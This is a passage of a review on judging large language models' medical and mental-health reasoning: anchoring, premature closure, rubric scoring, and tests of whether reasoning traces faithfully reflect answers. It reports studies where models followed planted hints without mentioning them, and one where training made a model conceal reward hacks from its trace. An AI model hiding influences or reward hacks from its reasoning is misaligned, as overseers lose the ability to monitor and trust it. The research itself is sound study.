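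Models that write better-scoring reasoning traces tend to be more accurate, but the relationship is loose. The paper's results give a correlation of 0.56, although its abstract describes reasoning quality as "decorrelated from accuracy". The correlation accounts for about 31% of the variation between models, and with only 17 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. For example, GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.90 for its reasoning and 56.4% for accuracy, while MiniMax M2.1 averaged 7.82 and 66.3%, the second-highest accuracy in the test.

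A correlation between model averages can help a hospital choose a model, but a doctor cannot use it to judge whether a good trace from that model makes its diagnosis more likely to be right, because the paper does not compare high-scoring and low-scoring traces from the same model. The nearest evidence is that, from the first round to the last, most models' reasoning scores rose slightly even though they requested less data and fewer of the diagnoses were fully correct. The stricter standard in the last round explains some of that drop in accuracy, but the rubric scores did not reflect the drop.

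### Rubrics that test more specific skills

Jiang and colleagues describe other instruments that come closer to measuring anchoring. In the script concordance test, test-takers read a hypothesis and a new finding, then rate how much the finding should raise or lower the likelihood of the hypothesis. Their ratings are compared with those of an expert panel. The test therefore measures the adjustment that an anchored reasoner gets wrong. When McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten models, even reasoning models scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice examinations. The models chose the most extreme ratings too often and too rarely judged that a finding made no difference.

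Those models overreacted to new evidence, whereas anchoring means reacting to it too little. Overreaction could still cause premature closure if one striking result led a model to stop considering alternatives. A reviewer who saw only the final conclusion might mistake this for anchoring and recommend the wrong remedy.

A total score can also hide the most serious errors. In another study that Jiang and colleagues review, clinicians wrote 184 marking criteria for five difficult scenarios and weighted them by importance. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety.

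### When the question is at fault

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 100 questions from MedQA and read its reasoning traces only for the seven it answered incorrectly. They describe anchoring as a key finding across multiple cases, though they count it only once in their table.

The two cases they cite as anchoring are poor examples. In the first, a three-week-old baby had green vomit, and they conclude that R1 fixated on duodenal atresia, a bowel blockage present from birth. But their notes show that R1 initially ruled out that diagnosis. Its trace eventually reached the correct answer, and R1 then gave a different one. In the second, a woman had respiratory failure after surgery. R1 did not anchor on its first idea in this case, because it initially leaned towards the correct answer, a blood clot, and later abandoned it.

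R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters when its answer was wrong, compared with 3,648 when it was correct. Moëll and colleagues suggest treating answers with fewer than 5,000 characters of reasoning as more reliable, but seven errors are too few to set a cut-off. Hard questions probably produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, so length might be an easily checked warning sign even if it doesn't cause the errors.

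A wrong answer may be due to a faulty question. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on all 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set. It got 63 wrong. They traced each of those questions to the examination bank it came from and found that 26 (41%) were faulty. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them, and twelve were ambiguous in ways that the banks have since corrected. Moëll and colleagues did not report such a check on R1's seven errors. If the same share applied, about three of them would be due to faulty questions.

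The 41% is a share of o1's errors, not of all the benchmark questions, because Liu and colleagues did not look for faults in o1's reasoning on the questions it got right. They read its written reasoning for 37 errors and agreed on a category for each. OpenAI hides o1's raw trace, so they read explanations that the model wrote on request.

The largest category, with 11 errors, was misjudging the importance of findings. In one case, o1 emphasised a 76-year-old man's asbestos exposure and gave too little importance to his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking, which pointed to lung cancer. This could count as anchoring under Kenaston and colleagues' rubric, though Liu and colleagues do not use the word.

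Only one of the 37 errors was labelled as premature closure, but another four were categorised as starting treatment before completing the necessary tests. In one example, a patient had had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) and a normal first scan. The reasoning went straight to heparin, a blood thinner, when the correct next step was a scan of the blood vessels. By the clinical definition, this is premature closure on a plan, so the count of premature closures could be one or five.

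The 14 questions with missing figures may be better examples than either group. One required interpreting a pressure–volume loop that was not there, and o1 chose an answer without mentioning that it was missing. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a problem in any of the 26 faulty questions, while GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025, did so in six. Liu and colleagues reasonably left these questions out of their count of reasoning errors, but this removed the clearest cases of answering without enough information.

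### Whether reviewers can recognise a bias

Doctors have trouble applying bias labels even to a colleague's reasoning. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight case work-ups and pick out the biases in each from a list. The physicians belonged to a society devoted to improving diagnosis, so they should have known the subject well. They agreed on individual biases barely more than chance would predict, with kappas between 0.000 and 0.044. Norman, who criticised the vignette study in students, was one of the researchers.

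The physicians reported an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.75 when it implied that the diagnosis was correct. The difference is an example of hindsight bias, in which people who know how a case ended overestimate how likely that ending looked beforehand.

Kenaston and colleagues' annotators agreed closely, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.89, so the objection about low agreement does not apply, at least to their own team. Agreement was about as high for the detailed categories as for the basic division between correct responses, misreadings and reasoning errors, so it did not come only from recognising the many correct responses. The most likely reason for the high agreement is the rubric, which gave the annotators a sequence of narrow questions. Zwaan and colleagues had also chosen ambiguous cases, which would lower agreement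 in their study.

However, annotators can apply a rule consistently even if it is mislabelled. If the rubric defines anchoring as emphasis on a single fact, high agreement shows that both annotators could spot such emphasis, but not that an early fact influenced GPT-4 more than a late one would have. Another team with its own definitions might agree just as well internally and report quite different rates, as the o1 categories suggest.

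High agreement between reviewers does not rule out hindsight bias either, because reviewers who all know the outcome can make the same mistake. Moëll and colleagues and Liu and colleagues read only reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers. Kenaston and colleagues' annotators read both correct and incorrect responses, but they could see each answer while judging the steps. Researchers could test for hindsight bias directly by giving reviewers the same reasoning with the final answer hidden, or with a different outcome attached, and checking whether the labels changed.

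One way to reduce the problem is to define a bias by behaviour before anyone knows the result. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* applied preset definitions to how pathologists worked through a sequence of cases. The patterns appeared in 51.2% of the cases the pathologists got wrong, but also in 21.0% of those they got right. They were labelled biases in the first group and heuristics in the second, so the name still depended on the outcome. But the definitions of the patterns were the same for both groups, so the two rates can be compared.

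Reviewers can also describe errors without psychological labels. In *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, a study of eye-disease questions, two ophthalmologists classified reasoning errors with a kappa of 0.885. Their categories described what went wrong, such as ignoring a key sign or a key part of the patient's history. For the breathless man, a doctor who read "did not account for the tender calf" would know what to check, and the description would be correct whether the cause was anchoring, confirmation bias or ignorance.

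## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

A reviewer who notes that a reasoning trace "did not account for the tender calf" has found a fault in the text, but correcting it would change the advice only if the text helped produce that advice. In some of its explanations, ChatGPT Health named the danger and then advised waiting, which suggests that the advice can fail to follow from the written reasoning.

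Anchoring is especially hard to detect by reading the trace. Suppose the triage note leads a model to send the breathless man home. If the trace says that the nurse recorded heart failure and that this makes a clot less likely, a reviewer can see the anchor and object to it. But the trace might leave out the note and discuss his history and the fluid in his lungs. Every sentence could be true, and nothing in the text would show that the note influenced the conclusion.

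### Three ways to test a trace

Researchers usually can't see inside a commercial model, so they change something and watch what happens to the answer.

Testers can check whether a trace discloses an influence by inserting a hint, as in the earlier experiments with misleading suggestions. If adding "a colleague thinks this is heart failure" changes the model's answer to heart failure, the tester checks whether the new trace mentions the colleague. If the answer doesn't change, there may be no influence to disclose.

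A tester can check whether the facts cited in a trace affect the answer by removing them from the case. If the model gave a swollen calf as its reason for suspecting a clot, the tester deletes that finding from the vignette and asks again. An unchanged answer suggests that the model did not need the finding to suspect a clot.

A tester can also keep the case the same and alter the trace, by cutting it off after a quarter of its steps, deleting a step or changing a detail. The model then continues from the altered trace to an answer. If the answer stays the same whatever the tester changes, the trace probably did not determine it.

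### A wrong hint on exam questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 MedQA questions with a one-line hint that named a wrong option, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". Each model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning and then chose a letter.

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
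|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Software counted the mentions by searching for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed indirect ones. Even so, ChatGPT and Gemini almost never acknowledged the hint, though it had changed most of their answers. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it chose the hinted option in 80% of cases whether or not it mentioned the hint.

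Following such a hint can be reasonable, since whoever sets a question normally knows the answer, but the model's account of its reasoning can still be unfaithful. If the model chose its answer mainly because of the hint, an explanation that cites only the patient's symptoms leaves out the main reason.

The models wrote these short explanations on request. Afolabi and colleagues did not examine any private reasoning trace that came before them, and such a trace might have mentioned the hint. A clinician who saw only the explanation would still not learn that the hint had influenced the answer, but we cannot conclude from this result that a full trace would also have omitted it.

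If an explanation omits a cue, the omission means little unless the cue affected the answer. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. None of the models' explanations mentioned the position, but it had hardly any influence, since the models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of the questions that followed.

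### Removing the facts a model cites

In the removal test, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again. The answer changed 10% to 12% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers take this as a sign that the stated reasons often did not determine the answers.

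However, they removed the fact from the question, not from the reasoning, and it often still appeared elsewhere. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together point to Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The redaction removed "recurrent bacterial infections" but left the next sentence, which said the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. A model that relied heavily on the infections would therefore not be expected to change its answer.

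Even a clean removal can leave the answer unchanged when several findings point the same way. Suppose the breathless man starts with odds of embolism of 1:4, and that he has a swollen calf and is coughing up blood, each with an invented likelihood ratio of 8:

both findings: 1/4 × 8 × 8 = 16, a probability of 94%

either finding alone: 1/4 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%

neither finding: 1/4, a probability of 20%

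A model that gave both findings their full weight would still name embolism as the most likely diagnosis if either one were removed. The removal test would classify each as unnecessary, though together they determined the answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time cannot detect such combinations.

The paper also reports that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong, but the two percentages are of very different totals. For ChatGPT, 31% of removals led to a correct answer on the 8 questions it had got wrong, and 5% led to a wrong answer on the 92 it had got right. Per 100 questions, that is about 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 made wrong. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

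### Right answers and repeated answers

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) argues against assuming that an accurate and consistent model gives trustworthy explanations, as a hospital without time for such tests might. The researchers gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B (a Google model trained on medical text) and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model cited the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed these from the question one by one.

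Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. This happened less often with correct answers (21.2%) than with wrong ones (39.8%), and less often the more consistent a model's answers were across repeated runs (correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

Both patterns have a simpler explanation. A question with several clear clues tends to produce answers that are correct, repeatable and hard to overturn by removing one clue. A model that is guessing often changes its answer, whatever the researchers remove. With nothing removed, the six models on average gave their most common answer in about 88% of repeated runs, so two runs would disagree at least 12% of the time. If the removal test ran with the same randomness, chance could account for about half of the 23.3%.

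In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer about a newborn with a heart defect after "DiGeorge syndrome" was removed from the case. But the model had inferred that diagnosis itself, and the paper's outline of the case does not mention it, so there may have been nothing to remove.

Bolla and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. However, the concepts cited by a single model overlapped by only 3% to 14% between runs, so the low figure for pairs may reflect varied wording as much as different reasoning. The study supports the claim that a right answer does not prove the model used the reasons it gave, but it does not establish that right answers come with less faithful explanations than wrong ones.

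### From acute to chronic mountain sickness

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, editing both the questions and the reasoning traces. One question asks whether acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin or diltiazem prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, reasoned that acetazolamide prevents altitude sickness and correctly chose it.

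Xu and colleagues then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, which develops over years of living at altitude. The new trace described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", repeated the same argument and reached the same answer.

Other edits changed the patient's age or sex, or turned a phrase such as "reports" into "does not report". For each edited question, Xu and colleagues recorded whether the trace mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. The table gives the results for 10,615 edited questions.

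| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate, meaning the share of edited questions in which the trace does not reflect the edit and the answer does not change. They calculated it by matching words, which could miss a paraphrase, so they also had a language model judge the traces by meaning, which gave 74.3%. Both figures cover only the 11 open models, because they had not stored the traces of the three commercial models. The open models have 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards.

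Keeping the original answer after an edit was usually right. Two clinicians re-examined 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Acetazolamide, for example, is still a reasonable choice for chronic mountain sickness. The criticism therefore rests on the traces omitting the edits, but a sound explanation can leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. If a question asks which nerve supplies a muscle, the trace doesn't need to include the change in the patient's age from 40 to 75.

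The mountain sickness trace has a more serious fault, because it describes the wrong disease, but the answer does follow from it. The model misread the question, and that error may have determined the answer. The chain-decoupling rate therefore measures whether the trace matches the question, not whether the answer depends on the trace.

The 16.6% may matter more to a reviewer looking for anchoring. In those cases, a change in the question altered the answer without appearing in the trace, as a hidden anchor would. The share was 35.8% for the small DeepSeek-R1 model, although that model also had the second-lowest chain-decoupling rate, at 50.9%. Some of these traces may have changed in ways the search for the edit missed.

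### Cutting the trace short

Editing the reasoning traces tests more directly whether the answer depends on them. Xu and colleagues cut traces short, deleted steps, swapped steps and altered numbers, then had each model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score.

They also calculated an early-commitment rate, the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer after at least one of three cuts, which leave the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the reasoning steps. The rate was 93% for both reasoning models and 64% to 92% for seven of the nine ordinary open models. The other two scored zero because of formatting problems.

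Early commitment could be a form of premature closure inside a trace. Suppose the trace for the breathless man begins with his heart failure and the triage note, and only then discusses his calf. If the model still sends him home when the tester cuts the trace off before the calf is mentioned, the later discussion may not have affected the decision. A reviewer reading the full trace would think the model had considered the contrary evidence, when it had already settled on heart failure.

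The early-commitment rate does not establish premature closure. A model that settles on its answer three-quarters of the way through its reasoning still counts as committing early. After its reasoning is cut short, the model continues writing with the question still in front of it, so it can bring up the calf again and redo the missing reasoning. Premature closure also requires that the model decided on insufficient information, but a model reads the whole question before it writes its first word, so an early decision can be correct and justified if the question contains enough information.

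A sharper test would make the model answer immediately at each point where the trace is cut, then examine the cases where that early answer is wrong. If the model often corrects the answer in the rest of the trace, the reasoning is useful, but if it nearly always defends the answer, it has settled on one too early. The study that tracked R1's wrong answers through its traces came close to this test.

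Exam questions may also need little written reasoning. Nine of the open models were no more accurate when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly (a median difference of −0.4 points). But GPT-5 diagnosed the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases better with more reasoning, so its written reasoning probably contributed more to those diagnoses.

Xu and colleagues call the traces in their study decorative, meaning that the text does not determine the answer. They do not claim that it misleads. A doctor could still use a decorative explanation to check an answer, just as a student can check a sum with a different method from the one used to get it.

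### Whether an incomplete trace is unfaithful

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, arguing that a trace explains an answer only if its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion depends on those steps, and the text states every critical cause. A trace that omits a decisive hint fails the last condition, even if it looks sensible.

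They think the problem may come from how language models work. A model carries out many computations in parallel, but a trace is a single sequence of words and can describe at most a few of them. In one experiment they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up an approximate sum. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an inserted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

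Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and they checked the medical ones by hand. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. They reproduced the basic finding on general-knowledge questions, where at least 80% of traces did not mention the hint when it had changed the answer. But they argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account of a complicated process must leave something out.

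Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can influence an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava measured each route by mixing hints and traces from different runs:

direct effect = P(hinted answer with the hint and the original trace) − P(hinted answer with no hint and the original trace)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer with no hint and the hinted trace) − P(hinted answer with no hint and the original trace)

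Here P is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, and the "hinted trace" is one the model wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the traces carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They raised the probability of the hinted answer and lowered that of the other options.

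Their other argument is weaker. They had the models write many traces for the same question and found that, for one small model, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor reached about 90% with 16 traces. But 16 independent traces would reach 89% even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning him (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and at that rate a clinician who read one trace would miss the hint about seven times in eight. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra traces made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or formatting. A triage entry in a patient's record may resemble metadata more than a professor's opinion.

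The two sides agree on several points. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not describe every computation, can be useful for monitoring, and may be a necessary part of the computation on hard problems. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, and they too recommend causal tests. The two sides disagree mainly about how much it matters when a trace leaves out a cause of the answer.

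If the triage note led a model to explain away the breathless man's calf symptoms, a doctor can reject that step on medical grounds without knowing that the note caused it. If the note led the model to leave the symptoms out altogether, the doctor has to compare the trace with the patient's record to notice the omission. But to attribute either error to anchoring, somebody would have to run the case again without the note.

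Developers could try to train models to write more revealing traces, but training on the text of a trace risks making it less revealing. In one small training run of this kind, the model did not mention 36.4% of its reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly), up from 11.2%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

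## Counselling and mental health support

A scan can eventually show whether a breathless patient has a clot, but no test can show whether a client sleeps badly because of work, depression or a violent partner. A counsellor has to work that out mainly from what the client says, and clients often leave out what matters most. In a study of 35 consultations in British general practice, only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss, as Peart, Hafner and Rocher report in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

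In counselling, anchoring usually means fixing on the first account of the problem, often the client's own ("it's just stress", "I have ADHD"), and reading whatever follows as more evidence for it. Premature closure means offering a diagnosis, advice or reassurance before asking about other explanations or about risk, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home.

### Labels and risk judgements in psychiatry

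A known psychiatric diagnosis can become the anchor. *Diagnostic overshadowing* (Hallyburton, 2022) reviewed 25 publications on this error, in which a clinician blames the symptoms of one illness on another that the patient is already known to have. A doctor would make this error if the breathless man's record listed panic disorder instead of heart failure and the doctor put his breathlessness down to panic. For *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process* (2014), Shefer, Henderson and colleagues interviewed 18 doctors and 21 nurses at four UK hospitals. The interviewees described cases in which a mental illness had led to a misdiagnosis or late treatment. Doctors interviewed for *General practitioners' experiences of providing somatic care* thought that short consultations increased the risk. Interviews like these show how the error happens, but they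 don't measure how often it does.

Clinicians' judgements of suicide risk may be better than they look. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, but this figure covers only people who died. If clinicians had given the same rating to 97% of surviving patients, a higher rating would have been four times as common among those who died (12% against 3%), and the judgements would have carried some information. Because suicide is rare even among patients, most deaths will come from the large group that clinicians rate as low risk.

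Order effects are a useful test for anchoring in psychiatry, where experts often dispute the right answer. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. One version spread the person's difficulties through the text, and the other put them first. The order had no significant effect on the experts or the models. However, the sample was small, and Wodziński and colleagues say the change may have been too subtle. They compared the models' decisions, not their reasoning traces.

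The same experiment shows that professionals can disagree about the right answer. On average, psychologists decided that 5.4 of their ten cases needed long-term care, and physicians only 3.7, although the two professions rated the people's functioning similarly. Most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean self-care, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. The models' decisions and definitions were closer to the physicians'.

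### A client who blames work

A hypothetical client, a 38-year-old accountant, tells an assistant that she has slept four hours a night for a month because work is so stressful. The assistant replies that this sounds exhausting and that heavy workloads often disturb sleep, and it suggests putting her phone away an hour before bed. It has accepted her explanation without testing it. She may be right, though, and the assistant can still ask more in its next reply.

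She then mentions that she has stopped seeing friends and lost her appetite. The assistant answers that stress can cause both. It has anchored on her explanation, counting these changes as further signs of stress even though they fit depression at least as well as overwork. It could have tested her explanation by asking whether she slept any better during her last week off. If she didn't, the workload is unlikely to be the whole cause.

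Instead, the assistant drafts an email asking her manager for fewer clients and tells her that she should feel better once the busy season ends. This is premature closure, because the assistant has settled on a plan and a forecast without asking about her mood or her safety. While changing a line of the email, she remarks that her colleagues would be better off without her anyway. If the assistant replies that they surely value her, it closes prematurely again, because it reassures her before finding out what she meant.

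Asking whether she has had thoughts of killing herself would have changed the course of the conversation. The assistant must ask this after that last remark, and could reasonably have asked when she mentioned her friends and her appetite. It should ask even if work really is ruining her sleep. Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold implies that a question that takes only one sentence is worth asking even at a very low probability of danger. If she says yes, the assistant should address her immediate safety before the email.

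### Agreement and inquiry

When an accountant blames the busy season for how she feels, "That sounds exhausting" agrees with her about the feeling, while "You'll feel better after the busy season" agrees with her about the cause. Counsellors rely on the first kind of agreement to build a working relationship, and neglecting it can drive people away from care. In research that Peart and colleagues cite, women who met dismissive or judgemental doctors described withdrawing from further help. Of the two replies to the accountant, only the first would still be appropriate if her explanation turned out to be wrong, and asking this about a reply is one way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

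The distinction matters most when the belief is delusional. Suppose a client is convinced that his neighbours are watching him through the walls. An assistant can say that this must be frightening, and ask how long he has felt watched and whether he has thought of doing anything about it. If it advises him on how to stop them watching, it has treated the belief as a fact.

Models tend to agree too readily. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also describe a 2025 test by Moore and colleagues that used vignettes of common psychiatric symptoms, including delusions. Models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 raised compliance with the company's rules on delusions, psychosis and mania from 27% to 93% in internal tests. But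 a good first reply may not be enough. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) lists several recent studies in which repeated validation may have reinforced delusional beliefs.

*TherapyProbe* (2026) looked for such patterns by having simulated clients with six personas talk to three chatbots. It found 67 distinct ways the conversations failed. The most common type, with 19 of them, was the "validation spiral", in which the chatbot kept reflecting the client's feelings without offering another way to see the situation. The search was designed to find failures, so these counts don't show how often ordinary users would meet them. The test assessed only the conversations, not any hidden reasoning.

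Clients can also end an inquiry by refusing help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 public chatbots in September 2026. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. All the chatbots recommended outside help at first, but they varied widely in how many refusals it took before they stopped, and newer versions stopped sooner. The study counted recommendations in replies, but a counsellor who asked why the client didn't want to call a crisis line might do more good than a chatbot that repeated its phone number ten times.

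Asking more questions isn't always better. In research that Peart and colleagues cite, some users said an assistant's follow-up questions led them back to the same worries and made conversations hard to end.

### Warning signs spread over 21 messages

The accountant revealed her situation in pieces. To measure how much this matters, Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers in London on nine scenarios of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages and gives five hints of trouble. The hints come either one at a time, in every fifth message, or all together in the last one. Two of the support workers set the expected response, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The table shows how often each model's final reply met that standard, and how often it at least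 suggested support.

| Model | Met standard, hints together | Met standard, hints spread out | Suggested support, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The surrounding conversation was identical in both conditions, and the effect remained when the combined message repeated the hints word for word. Spreading out the hints therefore weakened every model's response. Grok 4.3 failed to acknowledge any distress in 57% of its replies when the hints were spread out, compared with 1% when they were combined.

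The 3% to 6% figures probably exaggerate the failure. Peart and colleagues scored only the reply to message 21, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor at message 11 and didn't repeat the advice could score badly. The support workers had also helped to write the hints, so they knew what to look for. Their expectations hardly changed when the hints were spread out, but they might have missed some in a real conversation.

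The study examined only replies, with reasoning switched off, so it can't show whether the models overlooked the earlier hints or noticed them and prioritised the task. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers' guidelines may explain part of the gap, but say their data can't confirm this. In these guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, whereas OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for.

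A scripted user also can't respond when a chatbot asks a good question. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations in which a second model played users with varying levels of suicide risk and openness, and could respond to the chatbot. Its responses make the conversation more natural, but they also mean that different chatbots receive different information.

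### Psychiatric diagnosis from written cases

Longer reasoning seems to make models more restrained in psychiatric diagnosis. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models on 106 teaching vignettes with 163 correct diagnoses in total.

| Model | Type | Correct diagnoses | False diagnoses |
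|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 125 | 108 |
| o3-pro | Reasoning | 135 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary | 124 | 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 127 | 86 |

In the study by Sarma and colleagues, the reasoning models gave significantly fewer false diagnoses but did not find significantly more of the correct ones. A model that stops at the first plausible condition would miss others, and reasoning did little to reduce missed diagnoses. In the one vignette where no diagnosis applied, every model gave at least one. But the prompt had stated that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses, so this result is weak evidence of the models' own judgement. The researchers scored only the models' answers, not their reasoning.

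Models find it harder to diagnose from real records. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 712 psychiatric records. The best model at naming the exact disorder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 59.7% of cases, and it chose the right broad category in 80.8%. Twelve psychiatrists then reviewed 360 wrong predictions and attributed 25% to wrong inference and 21% to omitted symptoms. They also saw incomplete analysis of the candidate conditions, which may be premature closure. Because they reviewed only wrong answers, hindsight bias may have affected their judgments. *MentalBench* (2026) found that performance fell sharply when models had to work from patients' own accounts instead of professional summaries.

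Models and clinicians may both favour familiar labels. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared them on first-person accounts of personality disorders. Borderline personality disorder made up 54% of all diagnoses, while the models identified only 3.5% of the narcissistic cases. The models could have settled too soon on the better-known label, or avoided "narcissistic" because it sounds like an insult. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy.

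### Stated reasons in mental health cases

In a few studies, researchers read what the models wrote. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 112 cases, each in a single message containing every relevant fact. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). In 97% of all their errors, they recommended more urgent care than necessary, so they rarely offered false reassurance once they had the facts.

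In the 23 missed emergencies, the chatbots often identified a severe deterioration in their stated reasons, but justified waiting a day or two because there was no suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health had reasoned similarly about the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. The chatbots' confidence was high in all 23 cases. The audit covered only these errors, so it doesn't show how often the same argument accompanied correct advice.

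In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in psychiatric screening. When models missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, their rationales often listed the symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping, functioning well or had support. These details deserve some weight because diagnosis depends partly on how far symptoms disrupt a person's life, but people can hold down a job and still be ill. Zhu and colleagues warn that the rationales are not direct evidence of how the models reached their answers.

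The opposite error is seeing illness in ordinary trouble. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, told eight models to act as therapists and write out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions about fictional people. One man sometimes felt worried or a little sad and had trouble sleeping, but got on well with others. The models' answers about him had looked harmless in earlier work, but their reasoning often treated his troubles as symptoms. Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 tags for stigmatising reasoning about such people, while the models compared with it received 40 to 58.

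Claude Opus 4.5 also did the tagging, although it agreed closely with human annotations on a sample of 100. Sankar and colleagues, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, conclude that models offer interpretations when they should withhold judgement or ask a question. Their test let the models answer "Do not know" but not ask questions, so it supports only the claim about withholding judgement.

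Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MiraMind*, describe a "restraint gap", in which a model's judgement is more specific or certain than the evidence supports. This is close to a definition of premature closure. They scored the written reasoning of 20 models as well as their answers, but many of the tasks required the model to choose a label for a short social media post, which itself discourages restraint.

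### Crisis messages in ChatGPT Health

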